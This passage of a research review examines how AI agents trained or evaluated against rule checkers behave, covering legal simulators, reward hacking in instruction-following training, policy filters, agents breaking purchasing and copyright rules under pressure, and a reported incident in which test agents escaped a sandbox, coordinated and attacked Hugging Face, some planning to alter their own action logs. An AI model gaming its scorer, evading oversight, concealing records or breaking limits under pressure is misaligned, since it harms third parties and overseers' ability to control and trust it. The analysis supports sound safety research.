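A coded rule can also be correct and still permit abuse. *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) simulates lawsuits in which a plaintiff and a defendant choose among 13 moves, such as requesting documents, filing a motion or offering to settle. A rule engine blocks moves that procedure doesn't allow. For example, a bankruptcy filing stops motions and document requests for 60 time steps. A simulated judge grants motions and imposes sanctions with set probabilities.

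In one sequence that Badhe describes, an agent repeatedly makes document requests of moderate size and offers to settle between them. Each request is valid and too small to risk a sanction, but together they drive up the opponent's costs.

Badhe compares four policies and gives each an exploit score. The score combines the costs and delays the policy imposes on its opponent with its use of settlement offers in weak cases. Sanctions against the policy lower the score.

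| Policy | Learns in the simulator | Win rate | Exploit score, lenient judge | Exploit score, strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | 74.2% | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Learned choice of tactic, GPT-4o picks the move | Yes | 57.1% | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o alone | No | 43.3% | 10.92 | 10.38 |
| Hand-written strategy | No | 25.4% | 23.24 | 25.09 |

The two policies that learn nothing in the simulator have by far the highest exploit scores, although Badhe presents the exploits as discoveries made by interacting agents. The reinforcement learner hardly needed to discover that burdening its opponent was worthwhile, because its reward added 0.20 points for each unit of burden on the opponent and deducted only 0.01 for each unit of its own.

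Badhe flags any score of 0.6 or more as exploitative. This threshold is low, since two litigants with equal fees and equally heavy burdens would each score almost 0.6 before either offered to settle. The average score was 24.6 at the lowest tendency to sanction and 25.7 at the highest, although Badhe writes that stricter sanctions reliably reduce exploitation.

The document-request example is more convincing than the scores. A checker that judges moves one at a time can approve every step of an abusive sequence, much as the coded stop line missed a car in the oncoming lane. Badhe suggests looking for long chains of burdensome moves and making a party pay more when it burdens its opponent disproportionately. Both remedies require a checker that judges the whole case.

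### What the coded rules leave out

Some gaps in these checkers come from the law itself. Krasowski and Althoff limited their encounters to two ships because, with three, the COLREGS can require a ship to hold its course for one and turn for another, without settling which duty prevails. The regulations also require a ship to minimise risk in an emergency but don't define how. Krasowski and Althoff wrote three emergency manoeuvres that seemed sensible, but acknowledge they cannot verify that these minimise risk. The agents had no collisions, but this result is therefore partly experimental rather than fully proven.

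Other gaps come from simplification. The duty to sail at a safe speed became a limit on the simulated ship's speed, although a safe speed is lower in fog than in clear weather. The agent also received the other ship's exact position and speed, which a real ship has to estimate.

A checker can also forbid more than the law does. Guidance from the US regulator excludes reckless trading from the definition of spoofing, so Byrd thinks a firm whose program learned to spoof by accident might not be breaking the law. His detector penalises the conduct anyway. He argues that firms should prevent it because it disrupts the market, but that is an argument for a stricter rule than the current one.

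The judge in Badhe's simulation also has the same tendency to sanction litigants however often they repeat a tactic. A real judge might notice the pattern and respond, but an agent trained against a fixed judge has no reason to expect such a response.

Researchers are unlikely to notice such gaps if they grade an agent with the same code that trained it. Sisask and colleagues found the mismatch over red lights because other people had written CARLA's version of the rule. Krasowski and Althoff's formal rules and Byrd's detector had no outside check. A second checker, written independently from the same legal text, would at least show where two readings of the law differ.

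## Language models rewarded for following checkable rules

Unlike the agents in the simulators, a language model can read a rule before it acts. A user can add "answer in at most 20 words" to a question, and a company can put its refund policy in the instructions for its customer service agent. Training can then reward the model for following the rule. Strictly speaking, such a model is not a checker-trained agent, because it receives the rule as well as the verdicts. In this section, "legal" refers to the law of a state. The other rules concern the form of an answer or a company's policies.

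### Scoring answers against each other

A verifiable reward is computed by a program that checks a language model's answer against a stated criterion, such as a word limit or a test that a piece of code must pass. Training maximises the average reward r(x, y), where x is a prompt and y is the model's answer. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts these programs, which always give the same answer the same score, with models trained to predict which answers people prefer.

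The most common training method is GRPO, which Frisoni and colleagues used to train chess models with rewards for legal moves. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and each answer is scored relative to the others. For example, a delivery company's model might be asked to tell a customer why her parcel is late in at most 20 words, using the word "bridge" at least twice. The checking program gives one point for each rule the answer follows.

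| Answer | Points | Relative score |
|---|---|---|
| "The bridge is closed, so your parcel will arrive tomorrow. We expect the bridge to reopen on Friday." | 2 | 0.9 |
| "The bridge is closed, so your parcel will arrive tomorrow." | 1 | −0.3 |
| "Bridge bridge." | 2 | 0.9 |
| A long apology that doesn't mention the bridge | 0 | −1.5 |

The average is 1.25 points and the standard deviation is 0.83, so an answer with 2 points has a relative score of 0.75 / 0.83, or 0.9. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. It therefore encourages "Bridge bridge." as strongly as the good answer, and discourages the second answer, which would have satisfied the customer.

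*MDP-GRPO* (2026) identifies three weaknesses of the method when a prompt contains several rules. One is that, as with the chess models, the model learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same score. The paper's remedies include sampling the answers with different amounts of randomness, which makes such groups less common.

### Rules that training never checked

The delivery robot could be tested fairly on a held-out rule only if something in its surroundings, such as a sign, marked that rule. For a language model, the prompt can state the rule. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) used such prompts to test whether a model rewarded for following some rules also follows others.

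The usual test of this skill, IFEval, has only 25 types of rule, and many models score above 80% on it. Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that developers had trained their models too narrowly on those types. They wrote 58 new types, each with its own checking program, for a test called IFBench. One rule requires two statements for every question, and another requires every Nth word to be in French. They also wrote another 29 types for training, none of which appear in IFBench. The table shows how a model with 8 billion parameters scored before and after training on the IFEval rules and the 29 new ones.

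| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, rule types used in training | 81.1% | 92.2% |
| IFBench, held-out rule types | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| IFBench rules on counting | 45.3% | 53.1% |
| IFBench rules on format | 35.2% | 64.3% |
| IFBench rules on words | 7.0% | 48.1% |
| IFBench rules on sentences | 13.3% | 36.7% |

Some of what the model learned clearly transferred to held-out rules, although it still failed on them more than half of the time. The held-out rules are also somewhat related to the training rules. The same team wrote both sets, and designed the training rules to teach basic skills such as copying, counting and formatting.

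Variety in training helped. Models trained on prompts with up to five or six rules did better than those trained on prompts with up to three, even though the test prompts never contain more than three. Scores fell when a rule such as "at most N sentences" had N between 20 and 40 in training but between 1 and 20 in the test. Training on a range that included the test values and extended beyond them worked as well as training on the exact test range, and often better. Similarly, Vafa and colleagues' Othello models performed better on unusual positions after training on random games than after training on championship games.

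Pyatkin and colleagues started with their 29 new types of rule and added between 5 and 25 of the familiar IFEval types. The full set gave the best score on IFEval but made little difference on IFBench. When they left out whole categories of rule, IFEval scores fell most without rules about length or keywords and hardly changed without rules about capital letters or format. Apparently the model could already follow some categories of rule, or learned to follow them from training on the others.

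How much of the gain transfers to held-out rules depends heavily on the training recipe. In a controlled comparison, Pyatkin and colleagues trained one copy of the model in the table by GRPO and another on pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts. The GRPO copy scored 89.7% on IFEval, compared with 79.7% for the other copy, but only 30.6% on IFBench, compared with 29.3%. This GRPO run gained about 5 points on IFBench's held-out rules, while the best recipe gained 19.

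### Compliance without an answer

A language model rewarded for following checkable rules can neglect the task itself. One training prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise its profit, and required at least 972 words and several keywords, including "shoulder" and "interview". The trained model kept repeating the keywords and never solved the problem. When Pyatkin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate how well answers met the underlying request, the answers the model had written before this training scored higher.

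Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, measured this loss in five small models and found the same weakness in much larger ones. When asked to include exactly five numbers in an explanation, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The checking program accepted this reply, but judges gave it 2 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the rule.

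Yoon and colleagues explain the problem with Bayes' rule. Let x be the request, c the added rules and y the answer. The probability of an answer, given both the request and the rules, is proportional to

p(c | y, x) · p(y | x).

The first factor measures whether the answer follows the rules, and the second measures how natural it is as a reply to the request. The checking program measures only the first. Simply rewarding the second as well led models to write repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Yoon and colleagues therefore use two answers from the untrained model as reference points, one written with the rules in the prompt and one without. They compute how likely the untrained model would be to produce each answer given only the request. A new answer whose likelihood falls between the two gets a bonus of 0.1 if it follows at least one rule. An answer below that range gets no bonus,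 and one above it gets a total reward of zero.

A bonus of 0.1 can by itself decide what the model learns, even when following every rule earns 1. This happens if, for example, all four answers about the parcel follow both rules and two of them also earn the bonus. Training subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation, so the two answers with the bonus get a relative score of 1 and the other two get −1.

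The table gives averages for the five models on IFBench.

| Training | Rules satisfied | Answer quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Reward for following rules | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| The same reward with the bonus | 34.6% | 4.59 |

The bonus preserved quality but eliminated more than half of the improvement in compliance. Pyatkin and colleagues got a similar result when they added a second reward for answers that a preference model rated highly. Their model scored 30% on IFBench, compared with 44.6% without the second reward, though it also learned from fewer answers per prompt. Some of the improvement lost to these remedies was probably worth little, since it came from answers like "Bridge bridge."

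A quality score can also fall because some rules make a good answer harder to write. To allow for this, Yoon and colleagues looked only at prompts where training had turned a violation into compliance. On these prompts, quality fell by 2.05 points with the plain reward and by 0.28 with the bonus. However, the two models were compared on different sets of prompts, and the model trained with the bonus may have learned to comply mainly where compliance was easy.

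Training on checkable rules also did little to help models follow instructions that no simple program can check. On three tests in which a judge model assesses such instructions, models trained with the plain reward beat the untrained models in only 14 of 45 comparisons, while those trained with the bonus did so in 40. Rewarding compliance with one set of rules can thus make a model better at following similar new rules but worse at following instructions in general.

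### Judging cases under three laws

The same method can use court and regulatory decisions as the criterion. *Context Reasoner* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 6,348 cases under the GDPR (the EU's data protection law), the EU AI Act and HIPAA (the US medical privacy law). In one case, a bank sent advertising to a customer who had allowed it to use her data only for managing her credit card. For each case, the model earns 1 point for correctly classifying the conduct as prohibited, permitted or not covered by the law, and 0 otherwise. The reward doesn't depend on the model's reasoning or the articles it cites.

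Training had two stages. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, first wrote out its reasoning on cases from the training set, and a program kept the responses that passed its checks, including one that the verdict was right. OpenThinker-7B, the model under test, learned to imitate 5,080 of these responses and then trained on the reward.

| Model | GDPR | HIPAA | AI Act | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
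| OpenThinker-7B, before training | 87.3% | 81.4% | 70.5% | 79.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.7% | 87.7% | 81.2% | 86.5% |
| OpenThinker-7B after imitation | 91.7% | 86.0% | 84.3% | 87.4% |
| OpenThinker-7B after imitation and reward | 92.2% | 88.4% | 84.3% | 88.3% |

Hu and colleagues report an improvement of 8.58 percentage points from their method, but the reward contributed only 0.93 of those points. They set aside a fifth of the cases for testing, including about 43 for HIPAA, so the reward's 2.3-point gain on HIPAA amounts to a single case. The reward's gain amounts to about three of 628 cases on the GDPR and none on the AI Act.

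Results for other models are also inconsistent. Hu and colleagues repeated both stages on six models from the Qwen family, and the reward raised average accuracy for three and lowered it for the other three. The reward was more useful for a weak model that had not first learned by imitation. Qwen2.5-7B, which started at 47% on the AI Act, gained 20 points there from the reward alone.

High accuracy is also easier to reach on some of these laws than on others. The conduct is prohibited in 78% of the GDPR cases, so a model that always answered "prohibited" would score 78%. Only 19 of the 211 HIPAA cases involve prohibited conduct. About four of those are in the test, which is too few to show whether the model recognises violations.

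The model was tested on new cases under laws it had seen in training, so the test doesn't show whether it can follow an unfamiliar rule. Other legal exams provide some evidence of wider transfer. On tasks in Chinese law, which was not part of the training, the trained model gained 6.6 points at predicting the charge and 9.2 at predicting the prison term.

The skill that transferred was judging other people's conduct. The experiment never gave the model a customer's data and an opportunity to misuse it. The model could be useful for checking another agent, although it would still be wrong in about one case in nine.

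### Rewarding the verdict or the reasoning

A reward for the verdict alone cannot distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) compares this reward with one that also covers the reasoning. A language model converted 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments into trees of issues, each with the plaintiff's claim at the top and the points it depends on below. For example, if a family sues an insurer after a death, the court must decide whether the death was an accident, which depends on whether its cause was sudden, fortuitous and external.

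The model under training receives the facts and the claim, and predicts the court's order. A judge model then awards up to 10 points:

- 5 for the correct order;
- up to 2 for raising the issues that the court considered;
- up to 3 for reaching the court's conclusion on them.

When there are four issues below the main claim, an answer earns 0.5 points for each issue it raises and another 0.75 for each correct conclusion. An answer that raises all four issues and gets three right but predicts the wrong order scores 4.25, while one that only guesses the right order scores 5.

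Lee and colleagues trained one copy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, with this full reward and another with an order-only reward, which gave 10 points for the correct order and nothing for the reasoning. On 300 test cases, the average score rose from 4.02 before training to 4.31 with the order-only reward and 4.77 with the full reward. The full reward also led to more correct orders, even though the order-only reward trained the model solely on getting the order right. Partial credit may explain this, since the model can learn from it which of several wrong answers came closest.

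However, the full reward made the model raise fewer of the issues. The scoring scheme helps to explain why. A difficult issue earns 0.5 points even if the model gets it wrong, but the mistake can lead to the wrong order, which loses 5 points. If a mistake on that issue raises the chance of a wrong order by more than 10 percentage points, the model scores higher on average by leaving the issue out. A client who wants to know every legal risk would still want the model to raise it.

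These results come from one training run per reward, so chance could account for some of the difference. The judge models were also more lenient than lawyers, often accepting a legal concept that was only similar to the right one. Lee and colleagues used different judges for training and testing, so the model is less likely to have just learned one judge's weaknesses.

The experiment measures legal reasoning but doesn't test whether the model acts lawfully. A model that predicts an insurer will lose in court can use that prediction to advise the insurer to pay, or to delay until the family gives up.

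### Learning from the text of a rule

Lee and colleagues also tried placing relevant statutes and precedents in the prompt, without any training. Finding these texts with a simple search raised the small model's score by about 0.4 points and improved both the range of issues and the conclusions. Even with the citations from the actual judgment, the score stayed below that of the model trained with the full reward.

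A model can learn some rules faster from a policy's text than from verdicts. For example, a model that trains on verdicts learns of an exception for customers who paid by cheque only if such a customer appears. Two groups have studied how to train a policy into a model's weights so that the prompt no longer has to contain it. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) uses between 1,000 and 30,000 training examples for most of its policies. One of its two models, Qwen-2.5-32B, completed tasks better after this training than with the full policy in its prompt. The researchers chose the two models partly because they differed in how well they followed a long policy in the prompt, so the advantage may be largest for models that do this badly.

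A policy stored in a model's weights can become outdated. *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* (2025) tests this case by training a policy into a model that handles text and images, then stating an altered version in the prompt. The model trained with the paper's full method followed the altered version better than models trained in simpler ways. This partly answers the earlier objection that a trained policy is hard to update, though the model must still be told about the change.

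Hu and colleagues' first stage also resembles training on text, because the model imitates reasoning that works through the articles of each law. Imitation accounted for 7.65 of the 8.58 points, far more than the verdicts did. The comparison favours imitation because it came first and left the reward less to improve. Imitation also needed a stronger model to write the reasoning and a checker to discard responses with the wrong verdict.

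### Prompt, training or filter

A company that doesn't want to retrain a model can state its policy in the prompt or put a filter between the agent and its tools. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls the first option a "Pretty Please" policy. It argues that prompts can guide a model but can't enforce rules, and recommends using ordinary code to enforce them wherever possible. For example, a $500 limit on transfers takes only one line of code.

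However, many policies exist only in prose, and models often misapply them. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests how well models apply a policy given in the prompt. The best model, GPT-5.5, averaged 54.2% on the main measure, and unfamiliar kinds of policy were the hardest. Another model's score rose from 23.6% to 52.4% when it considered one rule at a time, so combining the rules caused much of its difficulty.

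*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares putting a policy in the prompt with using a trained filter. The agent, Claude Sonnet 5, works with simulated databases under policies such as spending limits or a ban on opening other people's records. Another model writes requests intended to make the agent break these policies. The agent always uses a tool that the policy allows, so the filter has to examine the details of each action.

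To train the filter, Shang and colleagues had an agent respond to thousands of requests without seeing the policy and ran its actions in a sandbox. A program and a language model checked whether each action broke the policy. The filter, Qwen3-14B, learned to predict the results of these checks from information available before the action. In tests, the agent again proposed actions without seeing the policy, and the filter assessed them. The table gives the share of tempting requests that led to a violation and the share of legitimate requests that the agent or the filter refused. The "new" scenarios come from groups absent from training.

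| Method | Violations, similar scenarios | Violations, new scenarios | Refusals, similar scenarios | Refusals, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 98.5% | 99.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Policy in the prompt | 14.8% | 13.2% | 8.8% | 9.2% |
| Filter before training | 19.6% | 17.1% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Filter after training | 8.2% | 7.9% | 7.5% | 5.9% |

The prompt prevented most violations, but the trained filter prevented more and refused fewer legitimate requests than the prompt did. After training, though, the filter refused about twice as many legitimate requests as it had before in similar scenarios, and three times as many in new ones. It still worked well in new scenarios, but these used the same ten families of policy as the training data, so they don't test the filter on a rule left out of training.

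A filter that judges one action at a time can't make an agent carry out a required step, such as confirming a customer's identity before opening her account. *PolicyGuide* (2026) converts the policy into a chart of steps and uses an external program to guide the agent through them. This raised scores by an average of 20 points on a measure that counts a task as passed only if the agent succeeds in four separate attempts.

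Shang and colleagues never changed the agent's weights, so their results don't show how well an agent with the policy trained into it would have done. Two other studies compare training a policy into the weights with putting it in the prompt, but they use different models and policies and mainly measure how well an agent completes tasks, so their figures can't fill the gap in the table. A designer choosing among the three methods would need them tested with the same agent, policies and requests, with violations and wrongful refusals counted separately. She would also want to know whether training and a filter work better together, as they did for Neufeld's Pac-Man, and how well each method works when the policy changes.

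### When a model recognises a test

Comparisons of an agent before and after training can also mislead if the agent behaves better when it suspects a test, which was Hernandez Delgado's objection to proof of compliance. Suppose a model breaks a policy in 20% of cases when it takes the situation to be real and in 2% when it recognises a test. Before training, it recognises 30% of the tests, so the measured rate is

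0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 2% = 14.6%.

Suppose training changes neither of the two rates, but the model now recognises 80% of the tests. The measured violation rate would fall to 5.6%, and the researchers would report that training had removed more than 60% of violations, although the model would behave as before in real use.

Training on the text of rules could make this worse, because a model that has studied a policy may be more likely to detect when a scenario seems designed to test it. Reporting violations separately for runs where the model's written reasoning mentions a test would only partly help, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

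The problem hardly affects the legal exams of Hu and colleagues or Lee and colleagues, where the model gains nothing by concealing its ability. It is also not serious for rules about word counts, which a model has little reason to break when nobody is checking. It matters more for agents that handle money or records. In Shang and colleagues' simulation, an agent that suspected a test may have been unusually careful, which would make the 14.8% too low. But ordinary customers seldom write requests designed to provoke a violation, which would make it too high.

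## How current AI agents behave under rules they could break

Released models have already finished training, so researchers can only give them a task and a rule they are able to break, then record what they do. Three evaluations from the summer of 2026 did this. In this section, "legal" refers to the law of a state, though the incidents described later also involve limits a company set for its own tests.

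### A cheaper supplier

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve language models buy printer toner for a simulated company. Each model chose among five vendors, two of which held an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200 and delivered in seven days, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800 and delivered in two. The instructions asked for low costs and good delivery times, and included a note from the legal department about a new state regulation. Okamoto and colleagues counted the choice of a certified vendor as compliance.

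The note varied in how it presented the rule and how it described enforcement. One version ordered the company to use certified vendors for purchases over $1,000, another only mentioned that the state had enacted an environmental regulation covering such purchases, and a third said that certification was not mandatory. The note also either left out enforcement or described a small, medium or large fine, with audits more likely as the fine grew. Each model received each combination 25 times. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, extracted the chosen vendor from each reply, and two other models checked a sample. Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the twelve models tested, but extracting a vendor's name leaves little room for bias.

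Breaking the rule saved $2,400, which is g in the earlier condition for deterrence, qc > g. The small fine was also $2,400, and the note described an audit as unlikely, so the expected fine was well below the saving. An agent that only compared costs would therefore choose an uncertified vendor with or without the small fine. Yet ten of the twelve models always complied with the command when the note mentioned no fine, and some complied less when it added the small fine. The table gives compliance rates for five models.

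| Model | Command, no fine | Command, small fine | Information, no fine | Information, small fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 40% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 81% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 20% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 10% |

Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a well-known study of day-care centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because the fine turned a prohibition into a price. The same may have happened here, but the sentence that named the fine also said that an audit was unlikely, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the price from that of weak enforcement. The drop was also less general than the paper's introduction suggests, since five models still complied with the command every time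 when the note included the small fine.

The fine was only described in the prompt and never imposed. The result therefore shows how trained models respond to information about enforcement, but not what they would have learned from a penalty during training.

Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best. These averages include the version of the note that allowed any vendor, so some lawful purchases count as failures. The rates under the command are a better measure of obedience.

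Okamoto and colleagues then kept the informational version and added other pressures. When a manager had authorised staff to use any vendor, compliance fell to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and fine. A board policy of cutting costs had a more consistent effect and left five models with compliance of 4% or below. News that another company had paid a fine raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 92%. News that another company had escaped an audit lowered compliance, but reliably in only two models.

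A tight deadline had the largest effect. Under the deadline, with the small fine in the note, no model complied more than 9% of the time. Some models had rarely complied even without the deadline, but GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash fell from at least 84% to 9% and 0%, respectively. Adding an instruction to follow all laws regardless of what the user asked raised Qwen's compliance to 100%, but the other eleven models stayed at 45% or below.

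The models rarely overlooked the rule. Of the 6,743 violations that a judge model classified, 96% came with an explanation that mentioned the regulation. Mistral Small and Qwen were among the four most compliant models, but they had the highest shares of violations without such a mention, about 7% each. A company that relies on reading its agents' explanations would therefore miss a larger share of violations by these two models than by the others.

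### Photographs with a copyright notice

In the toner experiment, obeying the rule took money and time. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested a rule that required almost none of either. Agents chose one of 200 photographs for a web page, a piece of merchandise or an investor presentation. Half were in the public domain and came from the US National Park Service. The other half were copyrighted and came from a commercial library, matched to the first half in subject and quality. Agents could reliably tell them apart only by using a tool that displayed each file's copyright notice.

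A violation meant choosing a copyrighted photograph, which a program could detect from the file's label without a judge model. Hui and colleagues tested 11 models, with 240 runs for each combination of task and request, and compared them with 176 people. The table gives violation rates averaged over the three tasks.

| Agent | Plain request | Reminder to respect copyright | Hurried request | Hurried, "don't worry about licenses" |
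|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 38.3% | 10.8% | 40.4% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.4% | 13.3% | 42.9% | 25.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.0% | 18.8% | 47.9% | 52.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50.0% | 24.6% | 54.2% | 65.7% |
| People | 36.3% | 2.2% | 35.8% | 47.6% |

An agent picking photographs at random would break the rule about half the time. When given a plain request, Llama 4 Scout did no better than chance, and Claude 4.5 Opus, the best of the 11 models, did only moderately better. The reminder sharply reduced violations in every model, so the models could evidently find and understand the notices.

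Hui and colleagues read the records of 100 violations by three models to learn why the agents failed. In about 45, the agent never looked at a notice. In about 25, it read the notice but assumed the client already had permission, or lost track of which photograph was which. Only about 10 involved an agent that recognised the legal risk and put the user's wishes first. Most of these violations look more like carelessness than defiance. A filter that read the notices and rejected copyrighted files would have stopped all 100, if the notices were accurate.

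With the last request in the table, all seven proprietary models broke the rule less often than with the plain request, perhaps because any mention of licences made them more careful. All four open-weights models, which anyone can download and run, broke it more often. Llama 4 Scout broke it 65.7% of the time, which is more than a model indifferent to copyright would, so something other than the law must have made it favour the copyrighted photographs.

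The comparison with people is less precise. If each participant did one task, each combination of task and request had only about 15 people, and the 2.2% is a single violation. Even so, the reminder clearly worked better on people than on any of the models.

Hurrying the agents raised their violation rates by only about two to four percentage points, whereas a deadline nearly eliminated compliance in the toner experiment. This is probably because choosing the uncertified toner, which arrived days earlier, helped to meet the deadline, while using a copyrighted photograph saved at most the few moments needed to read a notice.

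### Orders from senior staff

In *Beyond Goodhart's Law*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents working in groups under pressure. They used language models to turn data protection laws, the EU AI Act and security standards into 847 checkable rules, then generated 4,128 scenarios in simulated offices with databases and files. For example, an agent might have to compile a salary report, which it could finish more easily by skipping a required security check.

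An auditor, either ordinary code or another language model, examined the full record of each agent's actions. The compliance rate is the average share of applicable rules that an agent followed, with more weight on serious rules, so a rate of 35% doesn't mean that 35% of the runs had no violations.

In one test by Zhao and colleagues, six models had compliance rates between 94% and 99% without pressure. When the request claimed a senior executive's authority, the rates fell by 49 percentage points on average. A tight deadline lowered them by 35 points. GPT-5's rate fell from 99.1% to 40.2% with the claim of authority and to 62.5% with the deadline. Under both pressures, twelve models completed between 81.5% and 98.2% of their tasks but had compliance rates of 18.2% to 52.1%. Several of these models were old by 2026, though GPT-5 did slightly worse than the older GPT-4o.

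Zhao and colleagues call such behaviour "Machiavellian", meaning that the agent strategically breaks rules to succeed. They measure it by the gap between success and compliance, but this gap would be just as large if the agents had forgotten a required step, and the copyright evaluation suggests that some of them probably had. The main results also don't separate the code's verdicts from the language model's, and the language model would be more likely to make mistakes.

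The software that coordinated the models made a large difference. GPT-4o's compliance rate was 38.5% when several copies divided the work under a coordinator, but 72.1% when a single copy wrote out its reasoning before each action. Zhao and colleagues suggest that dividing the work spreads responsibility until no agent keeps track of the whole policy. This is plausible, but each system's own built-in instructions may also have mattered. Differences in training cannot explain the gap of 34 percentage points, because both systems used the same model.

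### Satisfying the scorer

The verdict had no effect on the agent in these evaluations, but in training it can become the agent's reward, so the agent can gain by influencing it. Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores well without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an early example, a boat-racing program that learned to hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

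A checker invites this whenever its verdicts differ from the rule. The designer wants the agent to maximise R − λV, the task reward minus the penalty for a violation, but training can only use

R − λV̂,

where V̂ is 1 if the checker reports a violation and 0 otherwise.

An agent can keep V̂ at zero by obeying the rule or by breaking it without the checker detecting it. Suppose the traffic office judges the delivery robot by its log, and the log sometimes cuts out on Mill Lane. With a penalty of 7, a recorded trip down the lane scores 9 and the lawful route scores 10, but an unrecorded trip scores 16. Training will favour any behaviour that makes the log cut out. Improving the checker removes some of these opportunities, but a more capable agent is likely to find more of those that remain. OpenAI reports that the reward hacks it observes have become more complex as its models have improved.

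### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures skill at attacking software. Each agent had to use one specified weakness to obtain a piece of data that proved its success, and was told that it would fail if it used any other approach. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and offline, and ran them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that served as a constraint layer. But the agents got around it. About 1,200 communicated with one another, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

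Early accounts of the attack, such as the one in Fortune (2026), said that the agents were looking for answers to the benchmark. But METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked. They had soon found an unintended way to produce the data that the benchmark asked for, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the data they already had, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

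OpenAI still names the search for solutions as a primary driver of the incident. The two accounts are closer than they seem. METR used AI models to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack when it was busiest. The models labelled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking a solution or records of earlier attempts; an agent could have both motives. METR had no time to inspect these labels closely, and it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 very long records. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of that model.

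As in the toner experiment, the agents generally knew they were crossing a limit. METR writes that they knew the attack was unethical and outside their task. When the attack began, 533 agents had been in contact with the others for at least four hours, and more than 90% of these soon joined it. OpenAI quotes a few agents that refused.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. An honest attempt at an impossible task earns no reward, like the delivery robot's lawful trip after the bridge closed. OpenAI plans to train models with graders that also assess how an agent worked and reward it for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. An agent given an impossible task would then have a permitted way to earn a reward. But the new graders will also be checkers, so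 agents may learn to satisfy them without behaving well.

At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed interest in altering the records of their own actions because they expected to be checked. This suggests that penalising detected misconduct can encourage concealment, although the incident did not test penalties in training.

OpenAI also looked for causes in its own training. In one training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, attempts at complex cheating became more common, and training then reinforced them. In OpenAI's example, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package copied the original instead and received a high reward. OpenAI says such reinforcement "may have contributed" to what the model did in July. If so, the checker's mistakes rewarded the agent for breaking a rule, rather than only failing to teach it.

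Missing constraints also mattered. OpenAI had run the evaluation without many of the protections in its public products. It later tested how readily a model would attack computer systems during the same benchmark, and found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. OpenAI ran this test itself, and the result doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the instructions and how much from the software.

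### Tracing a violation to its cause

There have been other cases like the attack on Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during its own cybersecurity tests. Most were by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Ranking the models by these counts would require knowing how many tests each one took.

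These cases don't show which training method works best, because companies disclose little about how they train their models. An agent might open a file that its instructions told it to leave alone because a faulty checker rewarded similar behaviour in training, because the penalty was too small, because the training never covered such a rule, or because the developer relied on a filter that was switched off. The agent's behaviour would look the same in each case.

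Comparing models doesn't isolate the effect of training methods on compliance, since models also differ in size, data and much else. Okamoto and colleagues found that developers' descriptions of how they trained their models did not predict compliance. Models trained with reinforcement learning on agent tasks were among both the most and the least compliant, and so were models that their developers described as safety-aligned.

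Improvements are just as hard to explain. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says the model stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It credits changes ranging from the data used in early training to the grading used in reinforcement learning. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, even an accurate comparison of the two models can't show how much the new grading contributed.

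An outside investigation could examine such questions, but METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded how the agents' behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reported that since July METR has urged companies to let independent researchers investigate serious incidents, including how training and conditions of use produced the agents' motives. OpenAI could also test its own explanation by repeating the training run, otherwise unchanged, with a grader that catches the cheating, then comparing how the two models behave on impossible tasks.
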